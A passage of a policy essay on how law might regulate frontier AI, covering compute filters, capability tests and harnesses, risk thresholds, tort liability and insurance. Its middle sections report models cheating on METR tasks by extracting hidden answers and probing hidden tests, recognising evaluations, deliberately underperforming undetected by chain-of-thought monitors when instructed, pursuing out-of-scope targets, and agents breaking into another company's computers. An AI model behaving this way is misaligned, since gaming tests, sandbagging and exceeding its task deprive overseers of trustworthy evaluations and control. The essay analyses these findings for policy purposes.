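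Both scores are correct. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because every model is tested with the same one. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol's score came from the standard harness. A regulator worried about hospital attacks should care more about the higher score, since an attacker will use whatever harness works best. But someone may invent a better harness a month after the test. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, and the law would need a rule about when to test again.

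Developers usually know best how to get good results from their own models. OpenAI had a reason to look for better settings on ARC-AGI-3, because a high score is good publicity. If a high score on a hacking test brought legal duties, a developer would have a reason to stop looking early. The regulator would therefore have to specify how hard testers must try, such as how many attempts a model gets, how much money they may spend on each attempt and which tools they must supply.

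### Scoring the result and setting the cut-off

Even with the test and the harness fixed, the score can depend on what counts as success. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests for its work.

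METR calculated the result in three ways. The last column of the table compares each with an invented legal cut-off of 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over the 50-hour cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unclear |
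| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure | Apparently |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to learn whether Sol can do long software projects honestly. It is less clearly appropriate for a law about hacking, because a model that breaks into its test's hidden files has shown some hacking ability.

METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art based on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. These conclusions are sensible, but no statutory rule could have produced them from the measurements alone. They also depend partly on OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it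 changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Any cut-off reflects a decision about how much risk is acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding a margin of safety. Suppose the legislature considers a model intolerable once it can take over the replica hospital network in 60% of attempts. If testers believe better-equipped attackers could raise the measured score by 20 percentage points, safeguards should begin at a measured score of 40%.

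Raman and colleagues would also compare the model with a suitable base case, to see how much it increases the risk. The choice of base case can decide the result, because a new model may help an attacker enormously compared with a search engine but add very little compared with the model its developer released three months earlier. If every release is compared only with the previous one, a series of small increases could raise the risk well beyond what the legislature would have accepted in a single step.

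### Deciding when the evidence is unclear

OpenAI took most of August 2026 to classify Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this view the night before, based on expert assessments and preliminary tests from the previous few days. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, the company designated Astra its first Critical model.

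By then, experts had tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results are much harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, but OpenAI still had to infer from a few successes that Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems.

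A law would need to set out what happens during those 25 days. Astra's developer would have had no duties until September if they began only when somebody had shown that a model was dangerous, but would have had them from the first week of August if they began when nobody could rule the danger out. OpenAI acted on the earlier date and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. Anthropic had followed the same principle a year earlier. According to its *System card* (2025), it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the degree of help with weapons that called for its ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

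More recently, however, Anthropic has placed models below CB-2. In its July 2026 system card, it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, according to its Transparency Hub. In June, it also placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called that judgement much less clear than earlier ones and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

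A threshold reduces this doubt to a yes or a no. A developer can classify two models as "not CB-2" while being nearly certain about one and quite worried about the other. A regulator that received only the classifications would miss this difference, so it should also ask for the reasoning and the test results.

Developers also save work by comparing a new model with an older one. The Opus 5 system card notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed, and about as capable as Mythos 5 at AI research. This shortcut is reasonable when a company releases a model every few weeks, but a mistake about the older model can carry over to every model compared with it.

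### Models that recognise tests

Test results are harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says this happened around half the time.

Astra can fail tests on purpose as well as recognise them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection by monitors that read its chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning. The finding comes mostly from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and OpenAI's other evaluations found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. There is no good evidence here that Astra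 hides its abilities of its own accord, but a dishonest developer could instruct it to hide them.

This problem mainly affects findings that a model lacks a capability. A model can hide its ability to write a working exploit, but it can't fake that ability, because the exploit has to work. Test awareness therefore hardly weakens OpenAI's finding about Astra, which is based on things the model did. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 is based largely on things the model failed to do for red-teamers. Such a finding is only as reliable as the testers' grounds for believing that the model was trying.

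Tests of behaviour are the most vulnerable to models recognising that they are being tested. After OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that recognised the trap would have produced the same result.

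METR raised a similar concern about Sol. Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle whether they have, since outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

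Developers also revise their tests as they learn. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the Astra system card's changelog that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to the limits people set for it. The company added Astra's results on the new versions. Revising tests is good scientific practice, but a statute that made a particular test binding would have to specify which version counted.

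### Choosing safeguards

Crossing a threshold should lead to a specific protection. To guard against malicious users and harmful actions by Astra itself, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, added monitors that can stop a task, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI itself judged the remaining risk low enough for release.

The safeguards need their own tests. On OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Other layers of protection may stop many of the requests Astra didn't refuse, but an attacker can also try more than once. A regulator that relied on capability tests would have to judge how well these layers work together, which capability scores don't measure.

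Strong safeguards can also hurt the people the law is meant to protect. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. For example, Astra's safeguards might block a hospital's security team from testing its network while criminals are attacking it with another tool. This is a reason to keep harmless models from triggering the safeguards by mistake.

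### Combining a compute filter with tests

A test that seems fairly accurate can still miss dangerous models and flag mostly safe ones. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, and 5 of them could seriously help somebody attack a hospital. A test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, the regulator finds 4 of the dangerous models and misses 1. It also flags 9.5 of the 95 safe models, so fewer than a third of the 13.5 flagged models are dangerous.

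Now suppose the regulator tests only models above a compute threshold, which leaves 20 models, including all 5 dangerous ones. It still finds 4 and misses 1, but only 15 safe models are left to flag by mistake. The expected number of false alarms falls to 1.5, and 80 developers don't have to pay for a test.

The result is worse if one dangerous model used too little compute to pass the filter. The 20 tested models then include 4 dangerous ones, of which the test finds 3.2 on average. The regulator misses the other 0.8 and the untested model, a total of 1.8 dangerous models instead of 1.

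The regulator could make up for some of this by lowering the cut-off, since it has fewer false alarms to deal with. Suppose the lower cut-off catches 95% of dangerous models but flags 30% of safe ones. Testing all 100 models in the first case would then flag 28.5 safe ones, which might be unmanageable, while testing only the filtered group would flag 4.8.

| Procedure | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
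|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 100 | 4 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Filter keeps all 5 dangerous models | 20 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Filter loses one | 20 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Filter loses one, with a lower cut-off | 20 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

With the lower cut-off, even the flawed filter does almost as well as testing every model, with half the false alarms and a fifth of the tests. But a lower cut-off can't catch the dangerous model that the filter excluded from testing. If distillation and better algorithms moved 3 of the 5 dangerous models below the compute threshold, the regulator would find fewer than 2 of the 5, however strict its test was.

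A real regulator also wouldn't know any of these figures. It would see which models were flagged, but not how many dangerous ones the tests had missed. To estimate the 80%, it would need models it already knew to be dangerous, and there are very few. The errors may also be correlated. If one developer's models can all distinguish the same test from ordinary use, the regulator could miss every one of them.

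### The argument over capability-based law

In September 2026, days after releasing Astra, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on capability. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments are no longer enough when AI is speeding up its own development. He proposes duties proportionate to a model's capabilities and risks, so that the law can evolve with the technology. The law would include common tests, independent assessments and shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. He says that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules, and that democratically accountable standards should replace those rules.

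This fits the evidence about Astra quite well. In August, OpenAI was worried about the model's ability to break into well-defended software, which a FLOP count would have described poorly. Common tests would also make it harder for a company to choose the benchmark or harness that suited it.

But Lehane would apply the law only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers who work far from the frontier. A capability test alone can't do this, because to exempt a start-up before anybody has tested its model, the law needs something it can check first, such as compute, revenue or spending. So Lehane's capability-based law would probably need the kind of filter that its name seems to rule out.

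OpenAI has also been cautious about what should follow from a test. In June, it proposed mandatory federal evaluations before release but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may release the model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Lehane goes somewhat further and wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. A test whose result binds nobody would still give officials useful information, but it would hardly count as a threshold.

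The main argument for keeping a compute filter is that it spares small developers the cost of testing. The 2024 Transformer essay also proposes a way to update the threshold. A regulator would set it just above the models already known to be harmless, test every model above it, and raise it if those tests found nothing dangerous.

The method was designed for a time when dangerous abilities were still a prediction. Now that OpenAI has found one in Astra, the same logic gives regulators a reason to stop raising the threshold, and perhaps to lower it as smaller models catch up. Lehane himself expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to get closer and closer to today's frontier. Small developers have a good claim to an exemption while their models are far behind Astra, but that claim will be much weaker once one of those models can do what Astra did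 to the browser.

The exemption is especially contentious for open models. Lehane doesn't want frontier safety rules to become "open-weights policy by another name". In *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi replies to the wider campaign for open models. He argues that a law can't prevent catastrophes if it leaves open models free of hard restrictions no matter what they can do. He is right about any model capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the many weaker open models don't necessarily need the same rules, and a filter followed by a test is one way to separate them from the dangerous ones.

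Zvi was discussing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would bring much of California's and New York's approach into federal law. On his preliminary reading, its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, and it would not require them to keep catastrophic risk below a set level. On that reading, the bill would use an entity threshold and impose management-based duties, although the debate around it is largely about capabilities.

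Experts don't agree on the right combination either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked participants about 98 statements. They generally wanted several types of threshold with different purposes, but disagreed about the role of training compute and exactly how to set each type.

Any combination that includes capability tests will require the government to become better at measuring AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government track frontier models with a single index built from many tests, some of them private so that developers can't train for them. It also suggests a rule under which companies could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This rule needs no capability test, and a regulator can easily check the date, but it assumes that nine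 months is long enough for people to discover what the model can do.

Congress may not pass any such law soon. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks a bill that could win that much support might be too weak to be very useful. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress.

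## When does liability for harm make better use of what developers know?

Under tort law, injured people can sue AI developers for compensation even if Congress never passes an AI law. Courts act after harm has happened, so nobody has to decide before release whether a model is dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans for frontier AI, argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which often know best which ones are worth their cost. Hayek thought the price of tin gave people a reason to act on what they knew about their own uses for it. The prospect of paying damages can do roughly the same for developers, who know things about their models that no official does.

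### How much care would a developer take?

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when this succeeds. A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident happens, it does harm h. The expected cost to society is

x + p(x)h

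and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. At that point, another dollar of care would prevent just one dollar of expected harm. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes faces the same sum, so it chooses the same level of care.

In the model, the harm h differs between companies. Each company knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone, and the best it can do is require the care that would suit a company with average h.

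Suppose developer A sells an AI agent that orders drugs for hospitals, and developer B sells one that takes restaurant bookings. Each could cut its agent's chance of a serious failure from 20% to 10% by spending $5 million on extra testing. A failure would cause $100 million of harm in A's case and $20 million in B's. The regulator knows only the average, $60 million.

If developers have to pay for all the harm they cause, A will test, because $5 million of testing saves it $10 million in expected damages. B won't, because the same testing would save it only $2 million. The regulator uses the average, $6 million of expected harm prevented per developer, so it requires both to test.

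| Rule | Expected cost from A ($ million) | Expected cost from B ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 5 + 10 = 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Both must test | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 22 |
| Liability, but A can pay only 40 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| No rule | 20 | 4 | 24 |

The mandate costs $3 million more than liability because B's testing costs $3 million more than it saves. But liability loses this advantage if A is judgment-proof. If A has only $40 million to lose, it expects to pay $8 million without testing and $4 million with it, so it won't spend $5 million on tests. The total cost then rises to $24 million, the same as with no law, and the mandate becomes the better rule. Under liability, A would test only if it had more than $50 million to lose.

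The chance of not being sued has the same effect. If A could pay in full but expected victims to sue only 40% of the time, testing would again save it just $4 million.

A legislature can also combine liability with regulation. In Shavell's example, the harm that each of many companies could cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. He then varies how much the companies can pay and how likely victims are to sue.

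| Companies' assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best required spending if combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

If companies have assets of $80,000, the combined standard affects only those whose harm would be below about $13,000. The rest spend more than $70 anyway because they fear being sued. The regulator can therefore require less of the safest companies without making the dangerous ones careless. If companies have assets of $60,000, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to help, and the regulator has to set the standard as if liability didn't exist.

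This result counts against laws that protect compliant developers from lawsuits. US companies that meet a safety regulation can generally still lose in court. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay, describes two plans to change this for AI. California's SB 813 proposed to shield developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. Connecticut's new AI law sets up a milder pilot in which certification by an approved independent verification organization (IVO) helps a company in court but doesn't protect it completely. A full shield removes a developer's financial reason to do more than the standard requires, so the state would need a higher standard to get the same safety.

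### Must a court decide how careful the developer should have been?

The calculations so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts more often apply negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of liability, explains that a court needs to know how much harm the company caused under strict liability, but under negligence it also has to find out what the company did and work out which precautions were worth taking.

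A court hearing a negligence claim against A would have to discover that testing cost $5 million and would have halved the risk, which is the kind of knowledge the regulator lacked. The court's job is easier because it examines one company after one failure, with access to the company's records. But it can still be wrong, and Shavell shows that companies tend to take too much care when they expect courts to make random mistakes about how careful they were. Courts also can't demand precautions they can't observe, such as having A's engineers read the test results attentively, whereas strict liability gives A a reason to take those precautions too.

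Negligence also gives companies less reason than strict liability does to hold back a product that is dangerous even with proper care. Suppose A's agent would earn $12 million before the costs of testing and accidents. Testing costs $5 million and still leaves $10 million of expected harm, so society would be better off without the product. Under strict liability, A would pay for both and lose $3 million, so it keeps the agent off the market. Under negligence, A pays for the tests but isn't liable for the remaining harm, so it makes $7 million by releasing the agent.

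Negligence can work better than strict liability, however, when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. Under strict liability, a developer with $40 million doesn't test, because it may have to pay even if it does. Under negligence, testing protects it from liability completely. It therefore spends $5 million on tests rather than face a 20% chance of losing $40 million, an expected loss of $8 million. It would skip the tests only if it had less than $25 million, because its expected loss would then be below $5 million. This advantage depends on the court judging care correctly and charging a careless company for the whole harm.

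One argument for strict liability is that negligence is hard to prove. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains that developers are generally liable under current US law only if they neglected well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. A hospital can show that a surgeon skipped a routine check much more easily than it can show which training method would have stopped an AI agent from ordering the wrong drug, especially if no developer had ever used that method.

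Weil would therefore treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category courts use to impose strict liability on work such as blasting with explosives. Courts usually require such an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, and AI may not qualify because millions of people use it. But a dangerous activity doesn't become safer when more companies take it up, and Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should impose strict liability on dangerous activities even when they are common.

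Not everyone agrees that the difficulty of proof is enough to justify strict liability. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld says that many of his colleagues conclude from the opacity of AI that the businesses selling it should be strictly liable. He argues that the mainstream theory behind this reasoning is biased towards that conclusion. The theory treats insurance as an efficient way for those businesses to compensate victims, which assumes that insurance is available to them.

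### Which harms suit liability?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and how much each system costs to run. Under these conditions, liability is better for some AI harms and regulation for others.

A billing tool could send a hospital's patients the wrong invoices. A chatbot could steer ten million people to slightly worse bank accounts, costing each of them $3. An AI-assisted attack could shut down hospitals across the country.

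| Condition | Faulty billing tool | Bad banking advice | National hospital attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer and the hospital | Perhaps a regulator with data on many customers | The developer knows the model, and the government may know the attackers |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually | Often, since the total is $30 million | Probably not in full |
| Will anyone sue? | Yes, if the loss is large enough | Hardly anyone, for $3 | Many victims would try |
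| What does it cost to run? | Little, because courts act only after a failure | A great deal per dollar if each victim sues | Little before an attack, but regulation is cheap compared with the harm |
| Which method does this favour? | Liability | Regulation | Regulation, with liability in support |

The billing tool is the easiest case, and the hospital's own knowledge makes it easier. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell shows that if customers can judge each product's risk, they will pay less for risky ones, so companies will be careful even without liability. Liability matters more when customers can't judge the risk, which is probably common with AI tools. The Institute for Law & AI would let developers and business customers divide liability by contract, since they can negotiate over it. This would not apply to harm to outsiders, such as the patients, who didn't agree to the contract.

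One lawsuit comes fairly close to the easy case, though the victim wasn't a customer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* recounts that the solar panel company Wolf River Electric sued Google for $110 million after errant search results allegedly cost it $24 million in sales in 2024. Wolf River knows what it lost and whom it blames, and Google can afford to pay. A regulator that tried to check every search result in advance would have had little chance of finding these.

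With the banking advice, no customer will pay a lawyer to recover $3, so the developer can ignore $30 million of harm. Customers could bring a joint claim, but lawsuits are expensive even when they succeed. Shavell cites estimates that the US liability system costs a dollar or more to run for each dollar that victims receive. Lawsuits arise only after harm, though, whereas regulators have to pay for inspections even when nothing goes wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, considers this an important point in favour of negligence. The advantage is smaller when harm is frequent, and a chatbot may give bad advice every day.

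Courts can sometimes make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If a developer pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, making it pay four times the harm each time it is held liable restores the right incentive. In general, when the harm is h and the chance of having to pay is q, damages should be h ÷ q. Courts would have to know q, which depends on how often people detect AI harms and trace them to a developer. The developer may also be unable to pay the higher damages.

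For the national attack, the main objection to relying on liability is that the developer couldn't pay for the harm. Shavell gives nuclear accidents and widespread exposure to asbestos as examples of harm that can exceed a company's assets. His model assumes that companies know the risk they create, but the developer may know less than the government about the risk of an unprecedented attack. Shavell extends the model to cases where the regulator knows something about the harm that companies don't, and regulation becomes more attractive if the danger is greater than companies think. An intelligence agency that knows criminals are preparing to attack hospitals has this kind of knowledge, though it would be simpler for the agency to tell the developers.

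Courts haven't yet settled how far AI developers are liable, even for smaller harms. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* mentions lawsuits that seven families brought against AI developers in November 2025, and notes that courts have not extensively tested which harms developers may be liable for. Until courts settle this, a developer can only guess how much it will have to pay, and may prepare for too little or too much.

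### Can damages cover a catastrophe that hasn't happened?

Weil wants to extend liability to catastrophes. His summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two gaps in current US law. Plaintiffs have to prove negligence, and courts rarely have much freedom to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. He is highly confident about these gaps but says his remedies are much more controversial.

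In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, including human extinction. He would therefore make developers pay for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller, related accident happens.

Suppose a developer's AI agent has a 5% chance each year of breaking into a hospital's network and doing $20 million of damage. The same weakness creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 million from the break-in and $100 million from the catastrophe. If the developer only has to compensate hospitals, it can ignore about 99% of the expected damage. To make it pay for the rest, a court would have to add $2 billion in punitive damages to the hospital's $20 million, because 5% of $2 billion is $100 million.

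This resembles the h ÷ q rule, which also raises damages to cover harm the developer wouldn't otherwise pay for. The objection that punitive damages generally make companies too careful doesn't apply if the court sets the right amount. But the court has to base that amount on its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If the chance was really 1 in a million, the punitive damages should have been $20 million. Strict liability is appealing because a court can measure harm that has happened instead of predicting harm, and much of that advantage is lost under Weil's proposal. A jury would have to make the same kind of estimate as a regulator setting a risk threshold, with less expertise and after hearing only one case.

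A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, it could block the agent from every hospital network, which would stop the accidents and the payments but leave the weakness in place. In a comment on his proposal, Weil calls this a Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

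Weil would measure the connection as an elasticity, meaning how much the catastrophic risk changes when the developer reduces the smaller harm. The court should award punitive damages if better control over the agent would halve both risks, but not if the best fix for the hospital accident, such as correcting an error in a drug list, would leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. This restriction is sensible, but it requires another number that nobody can measure well.

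Weil also concedes that liability will deter too little if no smaller accidents come before a catastrophe. If an agent behaves well until it causes the catastrophe, courts will have no earlier lawsuit in which to award the damages. Regulation before release looks stronger here, though regulators would also struggle to recognise such an agent.

### Should developers have to insure?

An award of $2 billion won't influence a company that has only $200 million. Weil therefore combines punitive damages with compulsory liability insurance. The amount of insurance would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of his February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026). This version of liability would also need a capability test, to set the amount of insurance.

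AI Frontiers presents compulsory insurance as an alternative to letting developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Those organisations have a reason to be lenient, while an insurer has a reason to be stricter because it loses money if it underestimates the danger.

An insurer can make a judgment-proof developer careful only if it can observe the developer's precautions. Suppose developer A has $40 million and must insure against the full $100 million of harm it could cause. If the insurer can check A's testing, a fair premium is $10 million with testing and $20 million without it. A will spend $5 million on tests to save $10 million on its premium.

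If the insurer can't check whether A tests, A pays $20 million either way and has no reason to test. The requirement still discourages A from selling a product that earns less than $20 million, but it doesn't make the product safer. It might even stop a developer rich enough to pay for an accident from testing, which it would have done without insurance. The insurer could ask A to pay the first part of any loss, but A would test only if that part exceeded $50 million, which is more than it has. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance may be undesirable when insurers can't observe care, and that banning liability insurance can sometimes work better.

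Insurers have a history of improving safety when they can observe it. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged people to build with brick, spread knowledge about preventing fires, and improved firefighters' equipment. A researcher on insurance explains in a blog post published by the Institute for Law & AI that an insurer may do more to prevent fires than a homeowner would, because a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection. An AI insurer might similarly pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

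Some of the enthusiasm for regulating AI through insurance comes from people with a commercial interest. Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), has an email address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company didn't fund his research. The question in his title is still the right one, since insurers can't always observe risks as easily as fire insurers could see which houses were brick.

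Other developers might judge a rival's risks better than an ordinary insurer could, because they know far more about AI. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. This would give them a reason to check on their rivals, share safety techniques and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done for professional liability. However, each developer would have to let its competitors examine its most valuable secrets, and a careful company might have to pay for harm that a reckless one caused.

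### Can insurers price a risk without loss data?

Insurers usually set premiums by looking at past losses, but they have almost none to look at for catastrophic AI accidents. Suppose an insurer has observed developers for a combined 50 years without a catastrophe. Each developer's yearly chance of causing one could be close to zero, but a 6% chance would also produce such a record about one time in twenty. A fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about $600 million.

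Insurers are already reluctant to cover more ordinary AI risks. Tech Policy Press cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US authorities for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, attributed the reluctance to the belief that AI is too much of a "black box".

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* blames the retreat on a lack of information more than a lack of losses. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether their claimed safeguards exist. The customers most likely to have an accident may therefore be the most eager to buy cover, and those who have it may become careless. CSIS notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that even then insurers couldn't verify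 precautions well enough to reduce the risk as well as price it. AI is spreading much faster than cyber insurance matured.

Insurers may also prefer not to inspect their clients' systems. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by someone who worked in cyber insurance, explains that an insurer that scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing may face claims itself. Clients fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute. An outside scan reveals even less about an AI agent, because it doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do without approval or what happens when it makes a wrong decision. The article proposes independent measurement of AI risk, which would reintroduce much of an evaluator's work.

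An insurer could insist on seeing a frontier developer's test results before covering the developer. Premiums would depend partly on the dangerous-capability tests that regulators also find hard to interpret. The insurer has a stronger financial reason than a regulator to interpret them well, but only up to the limit of its cover. If it insures the first $10 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it has no direct reason to care about the other $990 billion. If the same model fails in thousands of hospitals at once, the claims may bankrupt the insurer, so it can be judgment-proof too.

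In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Daniel Reti and Weil suggest a way to spread the cost more widely. A developer would issue a catastrophe bond through a separate company that holds investors' money in safe assets. In normal years, the developer pays the investors interest, much as it would pay an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which becomes available to pay for the damage. Regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover.

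The money is already in the fund when the disaster happens, so the developer can't fail to pay that part. The interest rate would also give some indication of the risk investors expect. If they would accept three percentage points more than a safe investment pays, they probably think the yearly chance of losing everything is below 3%. This is about as close to Hayek's price system as catastrophic risk can get. But the price can't reflect inside knowledge of the model that investors don't have, and the bond pays only for disasters that match its definition.

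The government could insure risks that private investors won't. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster insurance programme for developers whose models exceed a threshold of effective compute. They would pay a fee for each training run based on its risk, which independent experts would help to model. CSIS suggests a federal backstop similar to the Price-Anderson Act, which limits and shares liability for nuclear accidents.

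A company may be able to pay a fee in advance for a risk even if it couldn't pay for the harm itself. In Shavell's pollution example, a company with $100,000 can't pay for a $1 million accident, but it can pay $10,000 for a 1% chance of causing one. The same applies to a developer whose assets would cover the expected cost of a catastrophe but not the catastrophe itself. However, the government would have to estimate the risk, and Trout recommends that it base the fee on effective compute, which is very hard to measure. Officials would then be setting the fee from a rough proxy instead of using developers' knowledge, which was the reason for starting with liability.

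### Can regulation wait for evidence of harm?

Liability makes a developer careful only if the developer takes the danger seriously. If developer A wrongly believed that testing would cut the chance of failure from 8% to 4%, it would expect to save $4 million and wouldn't spend $5 million on the testing. Years without an accident could encourage such a mistake. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Its nine successful launches made engineers more willing to neglect safety warnings before it exploded in 1986.

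Casper and colleagues are replying to people who want strong evidence of a danger before governments act on it. The investor Martin Casado, for example, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of other computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from very advanced AI. That is a fair objection to a precise risk threshold, but it also applies to Weil's punitive damages and to any insurance premium set with confidence, so it doesn't show that liability could deal with such risks instead.

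Waiting for evidence before regulating can also prevent that evidence from appearing. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Casper and colleagues think that companies won't share such lessons unless the law requires it. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that a particular person calling for more evidence is wrong.

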